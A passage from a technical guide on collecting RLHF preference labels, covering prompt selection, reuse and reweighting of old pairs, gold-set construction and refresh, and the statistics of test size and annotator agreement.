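| Best and worst of eight | Highest and lowest implied reward among eight responses from the current policy | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | One from the current policy, one from the starting model | 2 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | Half the pairs as in plain sampling, half optimistic against conservative | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

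PILAF did best in both experiments. It used one and a half times as much compute to generate responses as plain sampling, and the same number of labels per pair. The hybrid method, which always pairs a response from the current model with one from the starting model, came second in the batch experiment and last in the other. It used a modified training loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of the pairing.

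In the batch experiment, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. Feng and colleagues also count this as a saving in labels. But a team has a batch annotated before training on it, so it would save labels only if it knew in advance that it could order a smaller batch. The experiments used no human annotators, and real annotators may find some pairs harder to judge than the formula assumes. PILAF also has no benefit in the first round, when the current policy and the starting model are the same.

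### Which prompts to use

A random sample of recent traffic is the simplest source of prompts, but popular uses dominate it. Nie and colleagues first remove near-duplicates by grouping prompts with similar meanings. They then use stratified sampling, which sets the share of each kind of prompt. They match the mix of languages, conversation lengths and user aims to either real traffic or a chosen target. At least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no character may supply more than 3%. If one character accounted for a fifth of all traffic, a random sample of 20,000 prompts would contain about 4,000 from that character, which the cap would reduce to 600.

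Within each group, a team may want to concentrate on prompts that the policy handles badly. A common shortcut is to pick prompts whose responses get low average scores. Nie and colleagues found that this over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four, because their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations.

This is because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the overall level of the scores can't be compared across prompts. Nie and colleagues therefore switched to prompts whose responses varied widely in score, a measure that doesn't depend on the overall level. Suppose four replies in a long role-play score −3.1, −3.0, −3.0 and −2.9, while four answers to a request for advice score −1, 0, 2 and 3. Choosing the prompt with the lowest average would select the role-play, even though the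 reward model rates its replies as almost equal. Choosing the one with the highest variance would select the request for advice, which the policy sometimes answers well and sometimes doesn't.

They used this rule to choose prompts for training the policy, not for annotation. It should also work fairly well for annotation, since a wide spread of scores makes it easy to find two responses that differ. But if the reward model has never learned to score a feature, such as a picture, responses with and without it may get similar scores, and the rule will miss the prompts that most need labels. A team that uses the rule should still take a good share of its prompts from stratified traffic.

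Meta's A/B test of recent against older prompts suggests that the prompts should also be recent. For a team with live traffic, refreshing prompts costs far less than refreshing labels, so it is an easy improvement.

### Four simulated rounds

Once the new labels arrive, the team must choose which data to train the reward model on. Wolf and colleagues simulated this choice over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and main reward models with 70 million. A reference reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for annotators.

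In each round, the previous round's policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the reference model labelled the pairs. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, always from the same starting point, and used its scores to train the policy for 6,000 steps. To compare ways of handling the data, they reset the policy to its original checkpoint at the start of every round. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

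They compared three training sets for the reward model:

- the latest 1,000 pairs alone
- a sample from all rounds so far, held at the same total size in every round
- all the pairs so far, joined together.

All three did much better after four rounds than after one. KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the penalty formula, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The first-round policy's reference score fell below zero once its divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, reference scores stayed positive even at that divergence. Joining all the data gave the highest scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. The fixed-size sample scored slightly higher than the latest data alone. Drawing the sample so that each instruction appeared only once made little difference.

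Gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever option they chose.

Joining also increases the amount of data, so that by the fourth round the joined set has 4,000 pairs and the other two sets have 1,000 each. More training data reduced overoptimisation in earlier simulations, and Wolf and colleagues explain their result in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a team should add its old pairs to its new ones, but not that an old pair is as useful as a new one.

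If each round contributed equally, three quarters of the pairs in the fourth round's fixed-size sample came from earlier policies, yet the sample did at least as well as 1,000 fresh pairs. Resetting the policy may have helped. Each round began with the same policy that wrote the first round's responses, so the oldest pairs were still relevant to the start of training. A team that continues training from its latest policy would probably get less from them.

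When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average reference score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data, by averaging either the models' scores or their parameters. With the small reward models, this worked no better than using the newest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well by round four as combining the data.

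Simulated labels also don't get noisier as the responses become closer. With real annotators, the new pairs might be less informative than in the simulation, and if the guidelines have changed, some of the old labels might conflict with the new ones.

### Tests with human labels

Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data helps when the amount of data stays the same. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their initial models. They trained another on a set of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from the initial models and about 15,000 from each of the project's two later stages. They then trained a policy on each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy that came from the mixed data.

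This result is the best evidence that newer responses are worth paying for, because the number of labels can't explain it. But a third of the mixed set was old data, so the experiment gives no reason to throw old pairs away. The mixed set's greater variety might also have helped by itself, and the comparison rests on a single pair of training runs.

Llama 2 got worse at one skill when its developers left out older training samples. They trained it partly by rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to imitate it. For the third RLHF version, they used only samples from the second. The third version improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues then brought back the best samples from all earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem,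 though they gave no figures. Because these samples were examples to imitate rather than preference pairs, they offer only an indirect lesson for reward-model data, which is that a skill can fade when the latest batch contains few good examples of it.

### Reweighting the old pairs

Instead of treating all old pairs alike, a team can give more weight to those that resemble what the new policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues call their version of this off-policy corrected reward modelling. It needs no new responses and no new labels. The weight on each old pair is

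weight = (new probability of chosen response / old probability of chosen response) × (new probability of rejected response / old probability of rejected response)

where "new" and "old" refer to the current policy and the policy that wrote the pair. The team multiplies each pair's loss by its weight and retrains the reward model.

Suppose the old policy wrote short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. A short answer is now a ninth as likely as before, and a long one is nine times as likely.

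| Pair | Share of old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 81% | 1/81 | 1% |
| One short, one long | 18% | 1 | 18% |
| Two long answers | 1% | 81 | 81% |

The last column is exactly the mix the new policy would produce. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss therefore gives the reward model that best fits the new policy's pairs. Without the weights, the result is the model that best fits the old policy's pairs, however much data the team collects, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent.

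Only about 100 of the 10,000 old pairs contain two long answers, but these carry 81% of the total weight. As a result, the weighted set estimates an average only about as precisely as 150 ordinary pairs would. The loss of precision is greater with real responses, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply over hundreds of words.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power. In their language-model experiments the power was 0.001, which turns a weight of 81 into 1.004. Even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would get a weight of only 1.1, which is far from the full correction in the theory.

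The method still improved results considerably. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the reference reward model scored the policy's summaries above the human-written ones 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, 71.4% after two stages with reweighting and 73.6% after three. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the weights, because at each new stage Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty to hold the policy near its most recent version instead of its starting point. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for the full method with two stages and 71.7% with three. Each of those figures comes from a single seed.

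The formula also requires the old policy's probability for every response. A team can record this when it generates the response, or compute it later if it has kept the old checkpoint. The probability is usually unavailable for pairs from public datasets or closed models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses come from other models. The researchers could not get those models' probabilities, so they checked only the policies they were training. On 2,000 prompts, these policies gave their own responses higher probabilities than the dataset's responses.

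Weighting can't make up for kinds of responses that are missing from the old data, such as responses that include a picture. The method is most useful as a stopgap between batches. Any team that might want to use it later should store each response with its log probability, the checkpoint that produced it and the sampling settings.

### The case that old or weaker pairs are enough

Some experiments suggest that pairs don't need to come from the current policy. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, for example, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses no better than its own. They argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

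Geng and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The original developers of Tülu 3 had improved it with DPO, using responses that much larger models wrote and GPT-4o scored. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write every rejected one. They counted the larger Qwen model's response as better without judging the pairs, and this ranking agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time.

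The resulting model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on the original preference data. The gain extended beyond questions with fixed answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended responses, the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, compared with 32.8 using the original data. The recipe also worked on a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT.

Other results support this. Wolf and colleagues found that a fixed-size sample of mostly old pairs worked as well as fresh data. Ackermann and colleagues trained a better policy on the same old labels. Nie and colleagues used DPO on a small set of preference data, some of it from the earlier Llama 3.1, to make urgent fixes to safety and style. They found that this worked well in production even though the data weren't on-policy. On this evidence, a team might benefit more from spending money on improving its training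 method than on another 20,000 labels.

Several differences help reconcile these findings with the evidence for fresh data. Geng and colleagues trained for a single round, from a checkpoint with no preference training, and didn't test whether the same source would help again. After training, their model was about six points better than the Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses. When they instead used a Qwen model 11.4 points worse than the starting checkpoint, the average rose by only 2.1 points, less than the quality gap within the pairs would predict. So a fixed source of pairs probably becomes less useful as the policy improves.

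The training method matters too. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training, so its reward model has to be accurate on responses that no one has labelled yet.

A model trained on old pairs can also learn which direction to move in without learning how far to go. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response and trained it on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two. The model went on to write 81.1 headings per response, making nearly every word a heading. This supports their hypothesis, as they say, because both responses in each pair had fewer headings than the model already wrote. But no pair showed whether eighty headings are better than six. The lack of such evidence does no harm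 if more is always better, as with correct answers. For length, emojis or warmth, where people want some but not too much, a team needs labels on responses near the model's current level.

The size of the quality gap also matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who conclude that responses of similar quality are the most informative. A likely reason is that Geng and colleagues labelled responses by model size, which is less reliable when the two models are close. However, pairing the largest Qwen model with either of the next two sizes made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were so much better than the trained model's own that teaching it to avoid the rejected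 one suppressed good behaviour.

These results suggest that old or borrowed pairs are often enough for a first round of DPO, or for training a quality that people always want more of. Fresh pairs are more useful when a team trains hard against a reward model over several rounds, when people want only a moderate amount of a quality, or when the policy does something new. No experiment has tested this division directly. A fair test would train policies by both methods for several rounds, using equal numbers of old and new pairs with human labels.

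### Dividing 20,000 labels

Suppose a team has 60,000 old pairs, a policy that has just finished its second round, and money for 20,000 training labels, with a separate budget for testing. The published evidence doesn't determine the best split, but the following one is reasonable.

| Labels | Pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | New pairs on stratified recent prompts | Cover what users now ask and how the policy now answers |
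| 4,000 | New pairs on recent prompts with high score variance | Concentrate on prompts where quality varies most |
| 2,000 | New pairs on behaviours missing from the old data | Teach the reward model about new abilities |
| 3,000 | Cross-version pairs, one old response and one new | Put old and new responses on one scale |
| 3,000 | Old pairs, labelled again | Check whether the old labels still hold |

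New pairs get 14,000 labels, or 70% of the budget, because the reward model will score responses like these in the next round. If the team trains with DPO, it could generate the pairs with PILAF's rule. Otherwise, it could generate them from two or three recent snapshots. It should remove pairs with nearly identical responses before sending the rest out for labeling.

If the team splits the cross-version pairs evenly among six kinds of request, each kind gets 500. That gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on how often annotators prefer the new response. If they prefer it 58% of the time for advice but only 44% for poems, the poems have probably got worse, and the team should keep good older poems in the training data.

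The relabelled pairs need a baseline, because annotators disagree even when nothing has changed. If each annotator has a 73% chance of choosing the better response, two of them will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If two annotators in the same week agree on 70% of advice pairs, and new labels match the old ones on 69%, the team can keep all its old advice pairs. If new labels match the old ones on only 55% of poem pairs, the standard has probably shifted, and the team should set the old poem labels aside until it knows why.

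If the old labels are still reliable, the team trains the next reward model on all the data, a choice Wolf and colleagues' results support. The data then contains 60,000 old pairs and 17,000 new and cross-version pairs, so 78% of it is old. If the reward model remains weak on the new policy's responses, the team can count each of the 17,000 pairs twice, which raises their share from 22% to 36% without discarding anything.

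The split should change with circumstances. After the launch of a feature such as image generation, the 2,000 labels for new behaviours are unlikely to be enough, and the team could reallocate some from the stratified prompts. After a change to the guidelines, relabelling should get a larger share. If the policy has barely moved and the regular checks show no loss of accuracy, the team can postpone most of the order.

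## Building a gold set and replacing its items

A team uses its gold set to check annotators and to test reward models and automated graders. These two uses need different items, so the team should keep two collections. It mixes the check items, unmarked, into annotators' ordinary work. Once the labels on the test items are settled, it uses those items only on models.

### What each use requires

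A check item needs a label that a careful annotator would almost always give. Suppose annotators have to match the gold label on at least nine of ten check items. Someone who guesses passes about 1% of the time. If a careful annotator has a 97% chance of matching each label, she passes 97% of the time. If the pairs are so close that her chance is only 73%, she passes 20% of the time, and the team would dismiss most of its careful annotators.

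Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that check items should look like the rest of the work and have answers that are certain. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred. To find them, they run a reward model over unlabelled pairs and take those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then filter these pairs. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

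That figure is also why check items make a poor test of reward models. A reward model that is right on 95% of the most certain tenth of items and 60% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 63.5%, but it would score 95% on a test made of check items. The human filter matters too, because a reward model can be confidently wrong about a new policy's responses.

Liu, Cai and colleagues used 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific to compare gold pairs chosen this way with questions that contained an instruction, such as "Please select the first option". For each type of check, they compared annotators who got every check right with those who missed at least one, and measured how much better the first group did on ordinary pairs. The gap was larger with gold pairs, so gold pairs were better at identifying careful annotators. The researchers also suggest that gold pairs influence how people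 work, but this comparison can't establish that.

Items whose correct answer is certain are often easy, which limits what they reveal about raters. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) analysed logs from a search engine's in-house labelling platform and found that good workers did much better than weak ones on hard tasks but hardly any better on easy ones. Pairs that a reward model separates easily will therefore catch people who aren't reading, but probably not those who read without checking. A good set of check items includes some whose answer is indisputable but takes work to find, such as a pair of recipes in which one gives a dangerous cooking temperature.

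Paying annotators a bonus for passing can make adding gold items less useful. In the theoretical model of Liu, Cai and colleagues, annotators reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty in who passes would shrink exponentially as the team added items. When annotators adjust their effort, the variance shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items, so going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4.

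Test items have to resemble the pairs that the reward model will score, including the hard ones, and there have to be many more of them. Annotators who label training data shouldn't see the test items repeatedly, because what they learn from them could affect the training labels.

### From a sampled pair to a settled label

The team first samples prompts from recent traffic and responses from the current policy, then sets some pairs aside before building a training set. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 examples from each batch of preference labels as a test set. Because each batch came from recent versions of the model, the test changed along with the policy. The team should split the data by conversation, so that turns from one chat can't end up in both the test and training sets. Nie and colleagues keep the conversations they use for offline comparisons of policies separate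 from those they train on.

Holding an example out doesn't make its label reliable, so at least three people should then label each pair without seeing one another's answers, with the responses in random order. They should also be able to decline to choose. When Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, their annotators could choose a response or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". On the harmlessness data, they often chose "both are bad". The team should remove such a pair from a preference test, though either response could still test a grader that scores one answer at a time.

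Three annotators can all choose the response that most annotators would reject. If 73% of all annotators would choose response A, three picked at random agree on 41% of such pairs, and about 5% of those agreements are on B. If only 55% would choose A, three agree on 26% of pairs, and 35% of those agreements are on B. Adjudicators should therefore see every disputed pair and a sample of the unanimous ones.

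Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out their rules for human verification in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. A language model first writes notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to judge the pair. The annotator corrects the notes and then judges the pair. She must use a search engine to check factual claims, and for code she has a language model run it and verify that it works. She may consult other models but can't leave the decision to them.

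The adjudicator then writes down the reason for the label, along with whatever the team will need in order to revisit it. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How long does cooked chicken keep in the fridge? |
| Response A | Three to four days, with a note on storage |
| Response B | Two weeks, in a friendlier tone |
| First labels | A, B, A |
| Settled label | A |
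| Reason | B's advice is unsafe, and safety outweighs tone |
| Guideline version | 5, rule on health advice |
| Source | June checkpoint, with its sampling settings |
| Use | Test item, excluded from training |

The recorded reason makes the item maintainable. If the team later changes its rule on tone, it can keep this label because the record shows that the label was based on safety.

Test items can influence training even when they are left out of the training file. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected their data in eight iterations, training the reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and choosing the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the human-verified pairs. But they also used the verified pairs to decide what to label next. They retrieved eight similar unverified pairs for each verified pair the reward model got wrong, and fewer for each one it got right, depending on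 its confidence. For example, they retrieved three if it gave the right response a probability of 70%. They then put similar verified pairs into the labelling models' prompts as examples.

This uses expert labels efficiently, and it contributed to a collection of 26 million pairs. But accuracy on the verified pairs probably overstates accuracy on new ones, because the verified pairs were used to choose and label the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept a separate human-labelled set as a sanity check and reported their final results on public benchmarks. A smaller team can do the same by splitting its gold items, using some to guide labelling and reserving the rest for the final measurement.

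### Answers that ordinary annotators can't check

Three independent labels are little help if all three people miss the same error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested contractors from the pool behind ChatGPT's training data on code with planted bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out errors in code. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialised knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

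One remedy is to send such items to an adjudicator who knows the subject. Another is to add an error on purpose, so that somebody knows the answer in advance. The contractors in the OpenAI study inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described it as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an automated critic and were asked to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder to find.

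An answer and a copy of it with one added error make a preference pair with a dependable label, because the original is better even if it contains other errors that nobody has noticed. Such a pair is a good test of whether a grader notices the added error, but a poor check item for annotators, who will soon learn what pairs of nearly identical responses are for. For annotators, the team can instead plant an error in one response of an ordinary pair and have an expert confirm that it is serious enough to decide the comparison.

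Planted errors differ from the ones a model makes by itself. McAleese and colleagues also tested on bugs that reviewers had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. These were more natural than the planted bugs but less severe on average, and typically easier to spot, since a person had already spotted them. A team that uses both kinds should report a grader's results on each separately, because a single average would depend on the proportion of each.

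It is fairer to screen errors with a model that isn't under test. If the team keeps only the errors that its current grader misses, that grader will do badly on the test by construction, and any replacement will look like an improvement. OpenAI also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the edits weren't easy to detect. Small classifiers did poorly, but larger ones did better, so a capable grader may be able to detect the editing without understanding the bug.

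A written description of the error is also useful later, because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they could refer to a description of a known bug. They also tended to rate critiques based on their own bug descriptions more highly than independent raters did, so the person who plants an error shouldn't adjudicate the item. Adjudicators can use an automated critic, but critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist. In the OpenAI study, contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

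### Tests made only of unanimous items

Collecting several labels per item is expensive, so it helps to know whether they make a test more informative. For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each preference pair in a set from user traffic. They trained reward models on three versions of the set: only the unanimous pairs, every pair with all three labels, and every pair with one label picked at random. They then tested each model on items with one random label and on items where all three annotators agreed.

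| Training data | Pointwise, single label | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, single label | Pairwise, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All three labels | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| One random label | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

Training the pointwise model on unanimous pairs raised its accuracy by 0.01 points on items with a single label and by 4.02 points on items with unanimous labels. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to distinguish a trained reward model from the baseline.

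Noise should shrink such a gain but not remove it. Even if annotators guessed at random, all three would agree on a quarter of the pairs. A gain of 4 points on that quarter would add 1 point to accuracy on the whole set, unless the reward model got worse on the other three quarters. The 0.01 change is also one of the smallest in the table, where the pairwise models gained between 1.5 and 2.4 points on the same single labels. Chance may account for much of this variation. Nie and colleagues give no test-set sizes with these results, but with 1,000 items, each accuracy near 59% would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

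The conclusion about training data is better supported, at least for engagement. Reward models trained on one random label per pair did about as well on the unanimous items as those trained only on unanimous pairs. Extra labels are therefore more useful in the test set than in the training set. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with a factual answer may need stricter agreement in training too.

Testing graders only on unanimous items leaves out the hard cases. Suppose annotators agree on 40% of the current policy's pairs, and experts settle the rest. Grader X is right on 90% of the agreed pairs and 52% of the disputed ones, while grader Y is right on 86% and 62%. X does better on the unanimous pairs, but over all pairs Y is right 71.6% of the time and X only 67.2%. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because more of its pairs are close and fewer are unanimous.

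A gold set is better if it keeps both unanimous and adjudicated items and accuracy is reported separately for each. The unanimous items show fairly reliably whether training has worked at all, and the adjudicated ones show whether the grader can make finer distinctions. If an adjudicator can find no good reason to prefer either response, the pair has no correct label and shouldn't count towards accuracy.

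### Items that annotators recognise

A gold question stops working as a check once annotators can recognize it. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), when the pool of gold questions is small, workers see repeated questions and flag them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify gold questions together and then answer those more carefully than the rest.

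Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed a system that would let workers detect gold questions automatically, without sharing any answers. A browser plug-in turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often the question has appeared. Gold questions appear more often than ordinary ones because a requester has relatively few of them and shows them to many workers.

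Suppose a job has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold questions, and each ordinary question goes to three workers. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then gets pages of nine ordinary questions and one gold question. When 50 workers have finished the quiz and one page, each gold question has appeared 5.5 times on average. No ordinary question can appear more than three times, and most haven't appeared at all.

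Checco and colleagues simulated the attack using logs from real jobs in which workers classified political texts. In one job, where 4.4% of the questions were gold, workers could have finished in about a fifth of the time by answering only the questions the plug-in flagged. In a larger job with a similar share of gold, they would have saved about half their time. On average, their accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% they needed to remain in the job. The simulation assumed that every worker took part, so it shows how vulnerable gold questions are rather than how often people cheat.

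Check items are in one respect easier to recognise in preference labelling, because they repeat while ordinary pairs often get only one label. If 30 annotators each see 20 check items a week from a pool of 100, each item is shown six times a week on average. A small team of annotators who talk to one another could spot the repeats without a plug-in.

Checco and colleagues consider several defences. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% made the attack slower to take effect, but they estimate that this would have raised the job's cost by 54%. Collecting more labels on each ordinary question helped little. Keeping the same annotators for longer is more promising, since fewer new people have to take the entry quiz and each annotator sees a gold question only once.

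Programs can also generate gold questions, so that no two workers get the same one. A simple template isn't enough, because the plug-in groups questions with similar fingerprints and counts them together. For preference data, a team could take many unrelated pairs, have a language model insert a serious error into one response of each, and show each resulting item to only one annotator. At 600 showings a week, this would require 600 items, and an expert spending five minutes on each would need 50 hours to confirm that the errors were real and serious. Showing each item three times would cut this to about 17 hours. The scheme is based on how the attack works, but it would need a trial.

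For part of the checking, an expert can instead review a random sample of each annotator's finished work. This requires no prepared items, so annotators have none to recognise while they work.

### Items that become too easy, change their answer or were wrong

Test items become less useful as reward models improve, because more models get the same items right and the test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. This happened to RewardBench, a widely used public test of reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer tests didn't consistently rise.

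One of those newer tests, PPE Preference, uses visitors' votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. An earlier Skywork reward model scored higher than GPT-4o, acting as a judge, on RewardBench (94.3 to 86.7) but lower on PPE Preference (63.6 to 67.7). Visitors keep voting on answers from current models, so a team can draw a new sample whenever the old one becomes too familiar. However, the voters follow no guidelines, and one vote per pair is a noisy label, so scores can't get close to 100. A team with its own idea of a good answer still needs its own gold set.

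The team can judge how worn out the gold set is by the share of items that every recent reward model has got right. It can retire most of these items but should keep a few dozen, because a model that starts failing them has a serious fault.

A change in the guidelines can reverse a correct label. If a new rule discourages emojis, some replies that used to win will now lose. The team can search the written reasons for items that involve the changed rule and send those items back to an adjudicator. If 30 labels out of 400 should have changed and nobody updates them, a grader that applies the new rule perfectly will score 7.5 percentage points too low. The record should keep the old label next to the new one so the team can still reproduce its earlier results.

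Other labels were wrong from the start. Yeh and colleagues looked for these in HH-RLHF by comparing each human label with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. About 7% of the labels matched none of the eight, and another 19% matched one to three. In one pair, the user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labelled as better recommends asking the dog, while the rejected response suggests a dog bed and toys.

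They then drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and had three annotators label all 160 again. Among the pairs where no reward model had agreed with the original label and the new majority also opposed it, they attributed 64% to plain mistakes in the original labelling. That rate covers only some of the 40 pairs drawn at that level of agreement, so it doesn't imply that 64% of all the labels no reward model agreed with are mistakes.

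The same method can help an adjudicator choose which gold-set items to check, but it shouldn't decide the labels. If a team deleted every item on which the reward models disagreed with the human label, it would remove the evidence of errors that the models share. Models can also find mistakes that people have approved. McAleese and colleagues report that their critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless".

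Random label errors make a good grader look worse than it is. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect grader scores 95%, and a grader that is right 75% of the time scores 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 25, or 72.5%. Any real improvement also appears a tenth smaller.

### How many items a test needs

The size of a test set depends on what the team wants to learn from it. For a single accuracy p measured on n items, the 95% margin of error is

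margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 400 items and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 4.2 points. If the team splits those items evenly among eight kinds of request, each kind has 50 items and a margin of 12 points, which is enough to detect a very large drop in accuracy but little else.

Comparing two results takes more items. A common standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real change of a given size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. If the two results come from separate sets of items, the number needed in each set is roughly

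n = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / change²

Detecting a 3-point change when accuracy is near 75% requires about 3,270 items in each set (7.85 × 2 × 0.1875 / 0.0009).

If both graders judge the same items, the items are equally hard for both, and only those on which one grader is right and the other wrong affect the comparison:

n = 7.85 × (share of items where the verdicts differ) / change²

If the old and new graders disagree on 10% of items, the team needs about 870 items. A 3-point improvement would then appear as 87 disagreements, with only the new grader right on roughly 57 and only the old one right on roughly 30. The team has to estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot, because a rate of 20% would double the number of items needed.

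A team can also use the formulas to calculate what it can detect with the items it has, again assuming 75% accuracy and that 10% of verdicts differ on shared items.

| Comparison | Smallest change it detects four times out of five |
|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 400 items | 8.6 points |
| 200 shared items | 6.3 points |
| 400 shared items | 4.4 points |
| 870 shared items | 3.0 points |
| Two separate sets of 3,270 items | 3.0 points |

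These figures all assume that the items are independent. Ten pairs from one conversation contain less information than ten pairs from ten conversations, so the real margins are wider for a test set with many pairs per conversation.

### Refreshing a set of 400

Suppose a team has 400 test items and replaces half of them every quarter. It first removes items whose labels were wrong or whose answers have changed. It keeps 200 of the rest as anchor items, which will link the old version of the set to the new one. It then draws 200 new pairs from the current policy and labels them using the procedure above, which takes 600 independent labels, three per pair. If each annotator has a 73% chance of choosing the better response, the three labels will not all agree for about 118 of the pairs, and those pairs will need an adjudicator.

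The team should pick the anchors at random from the items that are still valid. If it keeps only items that the old grader got right, that grader scores 100% on the anchors and no other grader can score higher.

Now suppose the team replaces its grader in the same quarter. The old grader scored 78% on the old set, and the new grader scores 65% on the new set. To find out whether the test is harder or the grader is worse, the team runs both graders on all 600 items.

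| Grader | 200 anchors | 200 retired items | 200 new items | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 78% | 78% | 68% | 78% | 73% |
| New | 70% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The old grader's score drops from 78% to 73% when only the items change, so 5 of the 13 points come from a harder test. The new grader scores 8 points below the old one on the new set, so the other 8 points come from a worse grader. With 10% of verdicts differing, the margin of error on those 8 points is about 4.2 points with the anchors alone and 2.4 with all 600 items. The 5-point estimate is less certain, with a margin of 4.3 points, because it compares two different groups of 200 items.

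If the new grader had matched the old one on the anchors and done worse only on the new items, it would probably be misjudging something the policy had recently started doing. The team could then read the new items the grader got wrong and look for a common feature, such as pictures.

Anchors matter most when the team can't run the old grader again. An outside provider may have withdrawn the model, or the graders may be people whose habits have changed since last quarter. The saved verdicts on the anchors are then the only direct link between the two quarters, and with only 200 of them the team will miss many changes smaller than 6 points. A team that expects this should keep more anchors and replace fewer items at a time.

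Small errors also add up over several refreshes. If the team estimates the change in difficulty separately each quarter, with independent errors of the same size, the standard error of the total change after four refreshes is twice that of one refresh. The team can avoid chaining these estimates by storing one grader unchanged and running it on every new version of the set.

Under this schedule, an item stays in the gold set for two quarters on average, although about half of the new items last only one. Retired items can still help train annotators, and those with a written reason make good examples for newcomers if their labels still hold under the current guidelines.

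## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

A gold set covers only a few hundred pairs. Annotators often disagree on the rest of a batch, and the team needs to know how much, whether that has changed since the last round, and why. More disagreement may mean that annotators have become careless, that the policy's responses have become harder to tell apart, or that the guidelines lack a rule.

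### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Part of it is luck, since two people who guess between two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

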